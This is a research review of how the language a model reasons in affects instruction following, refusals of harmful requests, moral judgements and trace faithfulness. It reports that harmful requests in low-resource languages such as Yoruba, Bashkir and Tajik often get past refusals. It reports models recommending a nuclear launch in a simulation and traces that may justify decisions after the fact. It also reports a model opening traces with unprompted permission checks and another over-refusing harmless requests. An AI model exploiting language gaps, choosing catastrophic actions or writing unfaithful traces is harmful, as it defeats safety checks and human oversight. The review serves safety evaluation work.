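Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied this to the released Qwen model, using 2,000 prompts and eight responses to each. They trained four versions that differed only in their rewards. One was a control that got random scores, because earlier work had found that even random rewards can improve Qwen models.

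| Rewards | Fallback | Greek traces | "Think in English" obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 24.1% | 98.0% | 44.8% |
| Random | 22.1% | 98.1% | 44.1% |
| Correct answer, requested format, finishing in time | 2.5% | 98.2% | 48.8% |
| As above, plus matching the language of the question | 5.6% | 98.0% | 45.9% |
| As above, plus obeying instructions about trace language | 2.8% | 98.3% | 53.9% |

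Fallback fell to between 2.5% and 5.6% in all three versions with real rewards, and barely changed in the control. Each version was run only once, but chance is unlikely to explain three similar results from the same starting point. Almost all the traces were still in Greek, so this is also the best evidence that Greek traces are compatible with the requested format.

Compliance with the instruction to think in English improved less. Before training, the team had decided to call this behaviour trainable only if compliance rose by at least 15 points and reached 60%. It rose by 9.1 points to 53.9%, below both thresholds.

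A program that scores language can also reward bad output. Before training began, the team wrote 28 attacks on their scoring rules and found that an early draft of the rules gave full marks to fluent Greek with no calculation in it, so they required each trace to contain an intermediate result. They also fixed how the scorer read numbers. The original scorer had marked some correct answers wrong because it read the dot in numbers like 17.500, the Greek way of writing 17,500, as a decimal point.

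### How a language-consistency reward works

The Greek model already reasoned in Greek when reinforcement learning began. Most models don't, and rewarding them only for correct answers can make them stop using other languages. In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) showed this with two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They then trained M-Thinker with a language-consistency reward, which depends on the language of the response.

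They used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each response with others to the same question. If a response earns reward *r*, its advantage is

(*r* − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. M-Thinker's reward is −1 if the format is wrong, or if either the trace or the answer isn't wholly in the language of the question. Otherwise it is

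accuracy × (1 + alignment)

Accuracy is either 0 or 1. For alignment, a separate model gives a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the model's intermediate results match those in an English trace of its own.

The table shows how three reward schemes would score responses to a Thai question, assuming an alignment of 0.5. The soft scheme, which the team used for comparison, gives 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language.

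| Response | Accuracy only | Soft | M-Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English, correct | 1 | 0.9 | −1 |
| In English, wrong | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| In Thai, correct | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| In Thai, wrong | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

If the reward measures only accuracy, English earns more whenever the model is more accurate in it. With the soft reward, English still earns more on average if the model is over 11 percentage points more accurate in it (0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.11), and the gap is often larger for lower-resource languages. With M-Thinker's reward, even a wrong answer in Thai earns more than a correct one in English.

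The 7-billion-parameter model's results broadly follow this logic. The figures are averages for the five training languages (Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai) on 374 mathematics problems.

| Training | Trace and answer in the right language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 58.6% |
| Accuracy reward | 0.0% | 65.9% |
| Soft language reward | 76.0% | 56.6% |
| M-Thinker, first round | 99.2% | 57.2% |

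A second round of training raised M-Thinker's accuracy to 61.8%, still below that of the model that had stopped using any of the five languages. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, training with the soft reward produced no responses in the right language for any of the five.

The Greek model, by contrast, kept reasoning in Greek even though its reward didn't depend on language. The difference is probably due to the language each model used before this training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the sampled responses. Nearly all the Greek model's traces were in Greek, so there was little English to reinforce. M-Thinker's starting models mostly used English, including in most of their correct answers.

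Zhang and colleagues measured only language and mathematical accuracy, so their results can't show whether M-Thinker follows other instructions. *Building Multilingual Bridges* includes a later test of the 7-billion-parameter version on Marco-Bench-MIF, the multilingual version of IFEval. The model scored 57.1% in English and averaged 28.2% in other languages. These scores are poor, but there is no score from before training, so the model may already have followed instructions just as poorly.

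### Japanese reasoning and an unexpected question

A language reward can also fail because the model never starts using the language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* reports this for Qwen-3-8B. The model first learned from a small set of Japanese traces and then got rewards for reasoning in Japanese. After 4,000 training steps, 6 of 192 traces contained any Japanese. After 15,000 steps the count was still 6, all from tasks that asked for Japanese output.

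The same method worked on Qwen-3-Swallow-8B, a version of the model with extra pretraining on Japanese text. It was reasoning in Japanese within a few hundred steps, and the finished model, CAT-Thinking, did so in 100% of traces, even for English questions. The test was lenient, since a trace needed only one hiragana character to pass, but the published examples are entirely in Japanese.

The training also led CAT-Thinking to open 643 of 758 traces (84.8%) with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. This happened in nearly every trace on three of the four tests and in 31% on the fourth, a programming test. In the published examples, the model usually writes "yes" and continues.

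The suggested cause is a rule in the first stage of reinforcement learning that gave no format reward to traces shorter than 10 tokens. Adding the question would have been an easy way to reach that minimum. Nobody has tested this, and the explanation seems incomplete, because the published traces are far longer than 10 tokens. In some of them, the model goes on to note that the problem isn't in a harmful category, which resembles a content-policy check. The habit may instead have come from GPT-OSS-120B, which translated the training traces into Japanese. Either way, the question isn't good evidence that the model has become more careful about rules.

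CAT-Thinking did worse than Swallow on three tests of moral and cultural judgement.

| Test | CAT-Thinking | Swallow | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday moral judgements from Japan | 86.7% | 88.3% | 70.8% |
| Moral judgements translated from English | 72.2% | 75.9% | 72.9% |
| Japanese cultural bias | 85.8% | 97.9% | 92.9% |

These tests measure judgement rather than obedience, but they are relevant to rules that a model has to interpret. Reasoning in Japanese may not have caused the lower scores. The training was mostly mathematics, programming and logic, and the model also scored lower on the moral judgements translated from English, which suggests a more general decline.

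The study includes one observation about following instructions but gives no figures for it. When training a second model to use tools, the developer found that it struggled to reason in Japanese and follow the required format for tool calls at the same time. The developer then created 5,000 new training examples by giving the model the correct tool call and having it write a Japanese reasoning trace leading to it. After training with these examples, the second model scored 19.6% on a Japanese customer-service test, compared with 16.8% for Qwen-3-8B. As in the Greek study, the model could learn the format once its training included examples that combined it with the new language.

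### Mixing the languages from the start

Greek and Japanese were each added to a model that already reasoned in English. *Building Multilingual Bridges* instead describes training a small multilingual model to reason in many languages at once. The model, Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, has 3.35 billion parameters and is designed to reason in the language of the prompt.

The model's training data had three parts. The model learned most of its problem-solving from English reasoning traces. It learned to reason in 44 other languages from translated traces, usually fewer than 5,000 per language. The third part was about 4.9 million ordinary instructions and replies in 67 languages, without reasoning traces.

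In a smaller experiment, raising the share of that last part from 0% to 10% increased in-language reasoning on school mathematics from 46% to 89% in languages for which the model had seen no traces. Accuracy rose from 49% to 67%. But at a share of about 40%, the model began to skip its reasoning. The same problem appeared in the Greek study when half the examples in its mixed recipe had no trace.

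Unlike M-Thinker's developers, the Tiny Aya team measured more than language compliance. They also trained a matching model on the same data, but with all reasoning traces in English. The table compares the two models on Marco-Bench-MIF. It also includes Qwen3.5-4B, which the team tested without forcing a reasoning language, with an instruction to think in the prompt's language, and with a prefill in that language.

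| Model | Traces in the prompt's language | Score, non-English prompts | Score, English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya, English traces | 7.9% | 52.8% | 71.2% |
| Tiny Aya, traces in the prompt's language | 96.8% | 50.7% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no forcing | 31.4% | 23.8% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, instruction | 33.3% | 21.2% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, prefill | 82.3% | 33.8% | 34.6% |

The Tiny Aya pair is the closest thing here to a fair test of whether training a model to reason in other languages makes it worse at following constraints. Moving almost all the traces out of English lowered the constraint-following score by 2.1 points. The same change lowered the score on harder mathematics much more, from 18.6% to 11.1%. Each model was trained only once, so the 2.1-point drop could easily be chance. That figure is also an average over many languages, so the drop could be larger in lower-resource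 ones.

Qwen3.5-4B scored 10 points higher on following constraints in non-English prompts when a prefill moved its reasoning traces into the prompt's language. This is the opposite of what one would expect if reasoning in other languages weakened compliance. But the model scored poorly even in English, and its prefilled traces on this test were highly repetitive, with many stuck in loops. The prefill also lowered its score on open-ended writing from 79.9% to 67.7%, so the gain on constraints may not extend to other kinds of instruction.

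## Do refusals and risky decisions depend on the reasoning language?

The reasoning language seems to have little effect on most refusals of harmful requests. It has a larger effect on some moral judgements and, in one model, on a simulated decision about a nuclear strike.

### Toxic prompts with English and native traces

In the most direct test of refusals, Tam and colleagues gave four models 2,000 translated toxic prompts, with reasoning traces in either English or the prompt's language. The prompts came from real chatbot conversations and had set off OpenAI's moderation filter. The table shows the attack success rate (the share of prompts that got a harmful response), averaged over the four models.

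| Prompt language | English trace | Trace in prompt's language | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7.7% | 7.4% | −0.3 |
| Spanish | 12.3% | 13.3% | +1.0 |
| Russian | 11.5% | 16.1% | +4.6 |
| Japanese | 9.9% | 9.5% | −0.4 |
| Korean | 4.6% | 3.8% | −0.8 |
| Swahili | 3.5% | 3.6% | +0.1 |
| Telugu | 0.8% | 1.6% | +0.8 |

The trace language changed the rate of harmful responses by a percentage point or less in every language except Russian. Russian has plenty of training text, so a shortage of text can't explain the increase. The Telugu rate doubled, but only from about 64 harmful responses in 8,000 to about 128, assuming every model answered every prompt.

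Tam and colleagues also claim more broadly that reasoning outside the hub languages reduces toxicity, but their averages don't support this. Excluding Chinese, which is itself a hub, switching to a reasoning trace in the prompt's language lowered toxicity in two of the six remaining languages, Japanese and Korean, and raised it in the other four.

The claim seems to rest on two of the models. According to the paper's text, English traces raised toxicity in QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B by 1 to 3.5 points for Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Spanish prompts, but the paper has no table of results for each model. For Spanish prompts, average toxicity across all four models was higher with Spanish traces. If the text is right, Spanish traces must therefore have raised the rate in the other two models by 3 to 5.5 points on average. The abstract more cautiously describes the safety results as specific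 to each language, which fits the numbers better.

These models were much worse at mathematics in Swahili and Telugu, so the rates in those languages may be low because the models misunderstood many of the requests or couldn't give a useful answer.

### Is the decision made before the trace starts?

The trace language may have little effect because models often decide very early whether to refuse. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models on harmful and harmless requests. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal state at the first token of the trace, whether the model would refuse.

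The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen refused request higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the text of the first token did little better than chance.

Next, Ri and colleagues kept the first part of a trace and sampled eight final responses from it. They measured how much the outcomes varied with the formula

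4 × *q* × (1 − *q*)

where *q* is the share of responses that refuse. The result is 1 if half refuse and 0 if all the responses agree. With only the first 20% of the trace fixed, the average was already below 0.2, roughly the value for a 95-to-5 split. Turning thinking off altogether left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request.

A prefill sets the reasoning language after the model has read the prompt, when its decision is already fairly predictable. This is consistent with the small differences that Tam and colleagues found. But the decision may not be fixed yet, so a prefill could still affect it by changing the opening of the trace. Ri and colleagues also didn't compare reasoning languages.

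Some evidence suggests that thinking affects safety more outside English. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) compares thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3-Next on harmful tasks for AI agents. The thinking version was safer in Ukrainian and Telugu. In English, it had a lower harm score (65.2% vs. 72.8%) but a slightly higher attack success rate (87.5% vs. 85.2%). The two versions were also trained differently, so the thinking itself may not be the cause of these differences.

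Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested in *ACTR* whether better traces would make answers safer. They gave Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B harmful requests in Chinese, Korean, Thai, Afrikaans, Nepali and Bengali. They replaced each trace with the one the model had written for the English version of the same request. The average attack success rate barely changed, from 16.09% to 16.03% for Qwen3-8B and from 8.41% to 7.99% for Gemma4-12B.

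This test didn't isolate the effect of the reasoning language, because models often write English traces for prompts in these languages anyway. But it shows that even a trace produced under the best conditions, with an English prompt, doesn't make a Nepali answer safer.

The models sometimes recognised a request as dangerous and answered it anyway. The table shows how often a safe trace led to an unsafe answer on AdvBench-X, a multilingual set of harmful requests.

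| Prompt language | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-12B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Chinese | 0.00% | 0.38% |
| Thai | 2.54% | 0.38% |
| Korean | 3.81% | 1.35% |
| Afrikaans | 4.44% | 1.35% |
| Bengali | 8.89% | 1.73% |
| Nepali | 13.97% | 0.77% |

Zhang and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' attention. While a model wrote its answer, its reasoning trace generally contributed less to the attention output in the other languages than in English. The languages with the largest gaps tended to have the highest attack success rates, though with seven languages and two models, this evidence is only suggestive.

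They then trained the models with a reward for answers that matched the trace in safety, which lowered attack success rates. An unsafe answer after an unsafe trace would also count as a match, so the method depends on most traces already being safe.

If a mismatch between the trace and answer languages is part of the problem, a Nepali trace might work better than an English one for a Nepali answer. An experimenter could test this by translating the safe English traces into Nepali and swapping those in.

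### How models represent refusal

Several teams have looked inside models for the source of the safety gap between languages. They varied the prompt language and mostly used models that don't write a reasoning trace, so their results are only indirect evidence about the effect of the reasoning language.

As a model processes a prompt, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers average the activations for a set of harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones:

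*r* = mean(harmful activations) − mean(harmless activations)

The result, *r*, is called the refusal direction. A prompt's score is how far its activation lies along that direction, and a higher score generally makes a refusal more likely.

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the refusal direction in 14 languages. The directions were roughly parallel, and changing a model's activations along the English direction also changed its refusals in the other languages. The German, Chinese and Thai directions had similar effects. So the models appear to use largely the same signal for refusal in many languages.

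But the signal works less well in some of them because the activations for harmful and harmless prompts are closer together. The table shows how often three models complied with the same 572 harmful requests.

| Prompt language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
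| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Yoruba was the only clearly lower-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Strengthening the refusal direction measured in English reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The directions measured in Bashkir and Tajik had almost no useful effect on refusals in any language, including their own.

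These failures may happen because the model doesn't recognise the request as harmful, or because it recognises the harm but doesn't refuse. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5 for harmfulness. In English, harmful requests average 8 and harmless ones 2. If the Swahili averages are 3 and 2.8, the model can hardly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If they are 4 and 1, it can easily tell them apart, but most harmful requests still score below 5, so it doesn't refuse them.

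Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue for the threshold explanation in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Yet scores along a direction measured in high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, although the scores of harmful prompts had shifted down.

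The threshold is only part of the problem. Aziz and colleagues adjusted it with a classifier, calibrated on 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language, that strengthened or weakened the refusal signal. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew substantially, from about 34 points to 54.5, but some harmful requests still got through.

### Four African languages

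Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected translations of harmful English questions, then rewrote them to fit local culture. The team measured how much of the English refusal signal remained in each language:

retained share = (*r*_English · *r*_language) ÷ (*r*_English · *r*_English)

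This is 100% if harmful prompts move the model's activations as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do, 0% if they don't move the activations along it at all, and negative if they move them the opposite way. The table shows the results for literal translations, measured at the models' 16th layer.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
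| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Swahili in Llama was the only case above 10%. The culturally adapted prompts gave similar results, so literal translation was not the main problem.

A small retained share doesn't by itself contradict Aziz and colleagues, because a classifier can separate two groups that are close together if each is tightly clustered. The negative values are harder to reconcile with their results, because they found Amharic separable in all three of their models, including a Llama model, while in this study Amharic prompts in Llama moved slightly in the wrong direction.

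The two teams used different prompts and measured different layers. Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where the direction most affected refusals (layer 10 in their Llama model), so they had a better chance of finding a signal. Oppong and colleagues didn't check whether the models refused, so a retained share of 3% can't be converted into a refusal rate.

All these teams measured the refusal signal while the model was processing the prompt, before it wrote a trace. For Swahili prompts, Tam and colleagues found nearly the same attack success rate with English traces (3.5%) as with Swahili ones (3.6%). These rates give no sign that an English trace helps by restating a Swahili request in the language where the signal is strongest.

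### When weak ability passes for safety

A high refusal rate can be misleading when a model can't write coherently in a language, because it can't give harmful instructions in that language either. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) gives an example in Hausa. Before any safety training, the model in that study refused all 500 harmful Hausa prompts, but a second model, acting as judge, rated 96.2% of the refusals as low quality and only 0.4% as high quality. The model often failed to engage with the prompt at all, and it was unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts.

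Poor comprehension can also make a model refuse less often. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 never refused a Yoruba prompt, although they refused many English ones. GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 points lower in Yoruba than in English. Even so, low measured harm in Yoruba often means that the model didn't understand the request, according to the study. Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, combined good comprehension with low attack success in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.

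This may be why some models appear safer in lower-resource languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports 22 model configurations that were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

The same problem could distort a comparison of reasoning languages. The table gives invented results for 100 harmful requests.

| Outcome | English trace | Swahili trace |
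|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | 90 | 60 |
| Harmful answer | 10 | 8 |
| Incoherent or unfinished | 0 | 32 |

With Swahili traces, the model refuses far less often, and harmful answers make up a larger share of its coherent responses (8 of 68, or about 12%), even though the attack success rate falls from 10% to 8% and makes the model look safer. If the scorer counted every incoherent response as a refusal, the refusal rate would rise from 90% to 92%, which would hide both problems.

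Testing a model on harmless requests helps distinguish refusal from a failure to respond, because a model that is only failing to respond will fail on those too. It can also reveal a model that refuses too much. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) tested two models in 11 non-English languages. Llama-3.1-8B refused too few harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless ones in all 11 languages, which a test with only harmful requests would have missed.

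### Safety training with translated traces

Developers can teach a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples whose reasoning traces explain the harm. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, Al Sahili (2026) asked whether those traces should be in the user's language. The study was a five-week project for a programme run by BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation.

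The experiment used about 1,000 English safety examples and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that already reasoned in the language of the prompt. The table shows the share of safe responses on two tests, averaged over English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi.

| Safety training | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English prompts and traces | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated prompts, English traces | 80.5% | 83.2% |
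| Translated prompts and traces | 82.6% | 84.2% |

Al Sahili concludes that translating the traces matters. The model trained on translated traces had the highest averages and often outperformed the model trained only on English examples, even in English. But most of the improvement came from translating the prompts, which added 14.5 points on StrongREJECT and 7.8 on JBB. Translating the traces as well added only 2.1 and 1.0.

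Those last gains could easily be chance. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts and JBB has 100 harmful ones. If the tests used all of them in each language, the gains amount to about 33 more safe responses out of 1,565 on StrongREJECT and 5 more out of 500 on JBB. The write-up doesn't mention repeated training runs. The multilingual versions may also have had more training examples, since each English example was translated into several languages.

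An automated judge scored the responses. The write-up includes no results for harmless requests, so we don't know whether the model also learned to refuse too often. The experiment suggests that safety training with reasoning traces in other languages is feasible, at least for one small model. None of the languages tested is as low-resource as Swahili or Yoruba.

### Moral dilemmas in English and Chinese

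The reasoning language seems to matter more for rules about harm, which often require judgement. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave nine reasoning models 847 dilemmas from an English-language internet forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection, and asked whether the narrator had acted wrongly. The models judged the dilemmas in every combination of story language and reasoning language, using English and Chinese for each.

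Li and colleagues changed either the reasoning language or the story language, kept the other fixed, and measured how much the share of guilty verdicts changed. Suppose a model finds the narrator guilty in 40% of English stories when it reasons in English and 32% when it reasons in Chinese, and the figures for Chinese stories are 38% and 31%. The effect of the reasoning language is then the average of 8 and 7 points, or 7.5 points. The effect of the story language is the average of 2 and 1 points, or 1.5 points.

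In the experiment, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of guilty verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while changing the story language shifted it by 3.5. These averages ignore the direction of each change, so random variation increases both, but it is unlikely to explain why one is about twice the other.

The researchers told the models which language to reason in, and excluded Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini from this comparison because neither would reason in Chinese. Chinese is a hub language for many models, so scarce training text can't explain the shift.

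Weaker reasoning in lower-resource languages could also affect a model's judgements. In *MET* (2026), Qwen3-4B read and answered moral questions in people's native languages. Forcing it to reason in the same language lowered its score by 2.17 on average, which the paper attributes to the model's weak multilingual reasoning.

### A simulated nuclear strike

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports the largest effect of a reasoning-language instruction. In its simulation, a model advises a fictional nation, Alpha, which is competing with another, Beta, for a resource. After nine rounds with a fixed history, the model chooses Alpha's final action on a scale from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them guarantees victory. The prompt says that Alpha's leadership "expects you to WIN" and doesn't mention ethics or civilians.

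For the main test of reasoning language, Touchent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a scenario in which Alpha already controls 55% of the resource and Beta 10%, so Alpha will win without launching. Touchent ran each combination of languages 30 times. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the launch rate, calculated from the number of launches.

| Prompt language | Requested reasoning language | Launches | Rate | 95% interval |
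|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 28 of 30 | 93% | 79–98% |
| English | Japanese | 11 of 30 | 37% | 22–54% |
| Japanese | English | 24 of 30 | 80% | 63–90% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 2 of 30 | 7% | 2–21% |

Asking for Japanese reasoning lowered the launch rate by 57 points with an English prompt and by 73 points with a Japanese one. Thirty runs are too few to give precise rates, but chance can't plausibly explain differences this large. The two English prompts differed only in the reasoning language they named, so a bad translation can't explain the 57-point drop.

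The prompt language may matter too. When the model reasoned in Japanese, Touchent found that a Japanese prompt lowered the rate from 37% to 7%, and a drop that large would happen by chance only about 1% of the time (Fisher's exact test). When the model had to reason in English, the rate fell from 93% to 80% with the Japanese prompt, which was not statistically significant.

The instruction to reason in a given language complicates the result because it changes the launch rate even when the language stays the same. All four conditions told the model that it "MUST think, reason, and write ALL your internal analysis" in the named language. With an English prompt and no such instruction, Sonnet launched in 40% of runs. Adding the instruction, with English as the named language, raised the rate to 93%. That 53-point increase is almost as large as the effect of switching to Japanese.

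The 37% rate for Japanese reasoning is therefore close to the rate with an English prompt and no instruction. Telling the model to reason in English may have made it more willing to launch, and telling it to reason in Japanese may have had little of that effect. With Japanese prompts, adding the instruction to reason in Japanese raised the rate only from 0% to 7%.

It is also unclear whether the model reasoned in Japanese before it decided. The required answer format puts the action before the reasoning, so the visible reasoning could be a justification written after the choice. The model may have done some hidden thinking beforehand, but Touchent could observe only the visible output. The experiment shows the effect of telling the model to reason in Japanese, which may differ from the effect of reasoning in Japanese.

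In a separate set of runs with no reasoning instruction, Sonnet used words about morality, human cost or excessive force in 80% of its Japanese explanations and 43% of its English ones. Among the English runs, it launched in 1 of the 13 with such words and 11 of the 17 without them. The words might reflect what led to the decision, or the model might have added them to explain a decision it had already made.

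### How far the nuclear result extends

Touchent tested nine models with prompts in different languages, without the reasoning instruction. The scenario above is called "dominant". In "balanced", each side controls 30%, and in "desperate", Alpha trails by 10% to 55% and can win only by launching. The table shows launch rates for six of the models.

| Model | Desperate, English | Desperate, Japanese | Balanced, English | Balanced, Japanese | Dominant, English | Dominant, Japanese |
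|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 90% | 93% | 17% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 97% | 88% | 97% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 behaved much like GPT-5.2. These four models and Gemini Flash 3 launched in most runs, whatever the language. Touchent concludes that language affects a decision only if the model already hesitates in English. But Gemini Flash 3 sometimes held back in English and was no more cautious in Japanese, so hesitation alone isn't enough for language to have an effect.

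This may also help explain why refusals depend so little on the trace language. If a model is almost certain to refuse a request, or almost certain to answer it, changing the language is unlikely to change the outcome. An effect would then be most likely on borderline requests, and an average over thousands of prompts could hide it.

In the dominant scenario, French and Portuguese prompts raised Gemini Pro 3.1's launch rate from 53% to 100%, but lowered Sonnet's from 40% to 0% in French and 17% in Portuguese. The results therefore don't show that models are generally more cautious outside English.

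Touchent suggests that Japanese text associates nuclear weapons with human suffering. This is plausible but untested, and the models almost never referred directly to Japan's history with these weapons. The Japanese word for Hiroshima appears once in 8,646 explanations. We could learn little about Swahili or Yoruba from an effect based on that history, and Japanese is not a lower-resource language.

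Restraint can conflict with compliance here. In the dominant scenario, Alpha wins whether or not it launches, so both choices satisfy the order to win. In the desperate scenario, Alpha loses if it doesn't launch. Claude Opus 4.6 held back in 57% of desperate-scenario runs with a Japanese prompt and 10% with an English one, so its greater caution in Japanese made it follow its instructions less often.

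## Do traces in lower-resource languages show what drove the answer?

People who read a reasoning trace to check on a model assume that the trace affected the answer. Researchers test this in two main ways. A damage test shortens or alters the trace and checks whether the answer changes. A hint test plants a suggested answer in the prompt and checks whether the trace mentions the hint's influence. A trace can do well on the damage test and badly on the hint test, because a model can depend on its trace without writing down everything that influenced the answer.

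Most of the evidence for lower-resource languages comes from tests that damage the trace. This evidence suggests that models often depend on their traces more in these languages than in English, but mainly for questions they could answer from memory in English.

### Damaging traces in 11 languages

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes damage tests of Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on school mathematics problems (MGSM) in 11 languages. A prefill kept each trace in the language of the problem, so the prompt language and the reasoning language changed together.

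In one test, the researchers changed a number in the last sentence of each trace and had the model answer from the altered text. The table shows how often the model gave the false number as its answer.

| Model | English | Chinese | Russian | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 56% | 71% | 69% | 62% | 53% | 51% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 26% | 54% | 53% | 53% | 59% | 28% |
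| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 12% | 59% | 54% | 56% | 60% | 40% |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 24% | 7% | 33% | 38% | 53% | 49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 2% | 5% | 4% | 4% | 20% |

The paper concludes that models rely more on their traces outside English. That holds for the larger distilled models, but the 7-billion-parameter one copied the false number slightly more often in English than in Swahili or Telugu. The difference also doesn't follow the amount of text in each language. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model copied the false number about as often in Chinese as in Swahili, but notably less often in English.

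The other test removed the last third of the trace, which cut the same model's accuracy by 27% of its original value in English, 16% in Chinese and 43% in Swahili. In Telugu, accuracy more than doubled. The full Telugu traces evidently lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model had gone off topic or begun to repeat itself by the end.

Qwen3-32B almost never copied the false number, and the paper suggests that it may have seen the problems in training. But removing the last third of the trace cut its English accuracy by 86%, which is odd if it had memorised the answers. It may instead have detected the error, because the earlier steps were still intact and it could have worked out the right number from them. A model that doesn't copy a planted error may therefore still be using its trace.

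### How early does the answer form?

A finer version of the damage test cuts the trace off at many points to see how much of it the model needs before it can answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), using three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and the same 11 languages, again with a prefill to match the trace's language to the prompt's. With no trace, accuracy on school mathematics was already around 20% in several high-resource languages, including English, French and Chinese.

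They wanted to separate answers that the model had worked out internally from answers it had copied from the visible part of the trace. Their latent reasoning score does this by combining two quantities at each cut:

score = ∫ *a*(*r*) × (1 − *g*(*r*)) d*r*, for *r* from 0 to 1

Here *r* is the fraction of the trace given to the model, *a*(*r*) is the model's accuracy at that fraction, and *g*(*r*) is the share of its correct answers that already appear in the given text. If 60% of answers are correct at one value of *r*, and a quarter of those already appear in the given text, that value contributes 0.6 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.45.

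The 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 in English, 0.45 in Chinese, and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. Liu and colleagues conclude that models have weaker latent reasoning in low-resource languages and so depend more on the written steps.

However, the score also falls when a model gets fewer problems right. Without the correction for copied answers, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.75 in English and about half that, 0.38, in Swahili. The damage tests above imply that this model's accuracy with full traces is also about half as high in Swahili as in English. So the model may form its answers just as early in Swahili but get fewer of them right.

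On competition problems (AIME), the English score dropped to 0.06 and the Swahili score to zero. Solving hard problems seems to require the written steps in any language.

### One wrong word in eight languages

Resck and colleagues, whose October 2026 study supplied the token counts at the start of this report, tested whether answers depend more on the trace in lower-resource languages. They used 1,347 multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. The questions covered eight subjects, four that mostly test knowledge, such as clinical medicine and world religions, and four that mostly test reasoning, such as algebra and formal logic.

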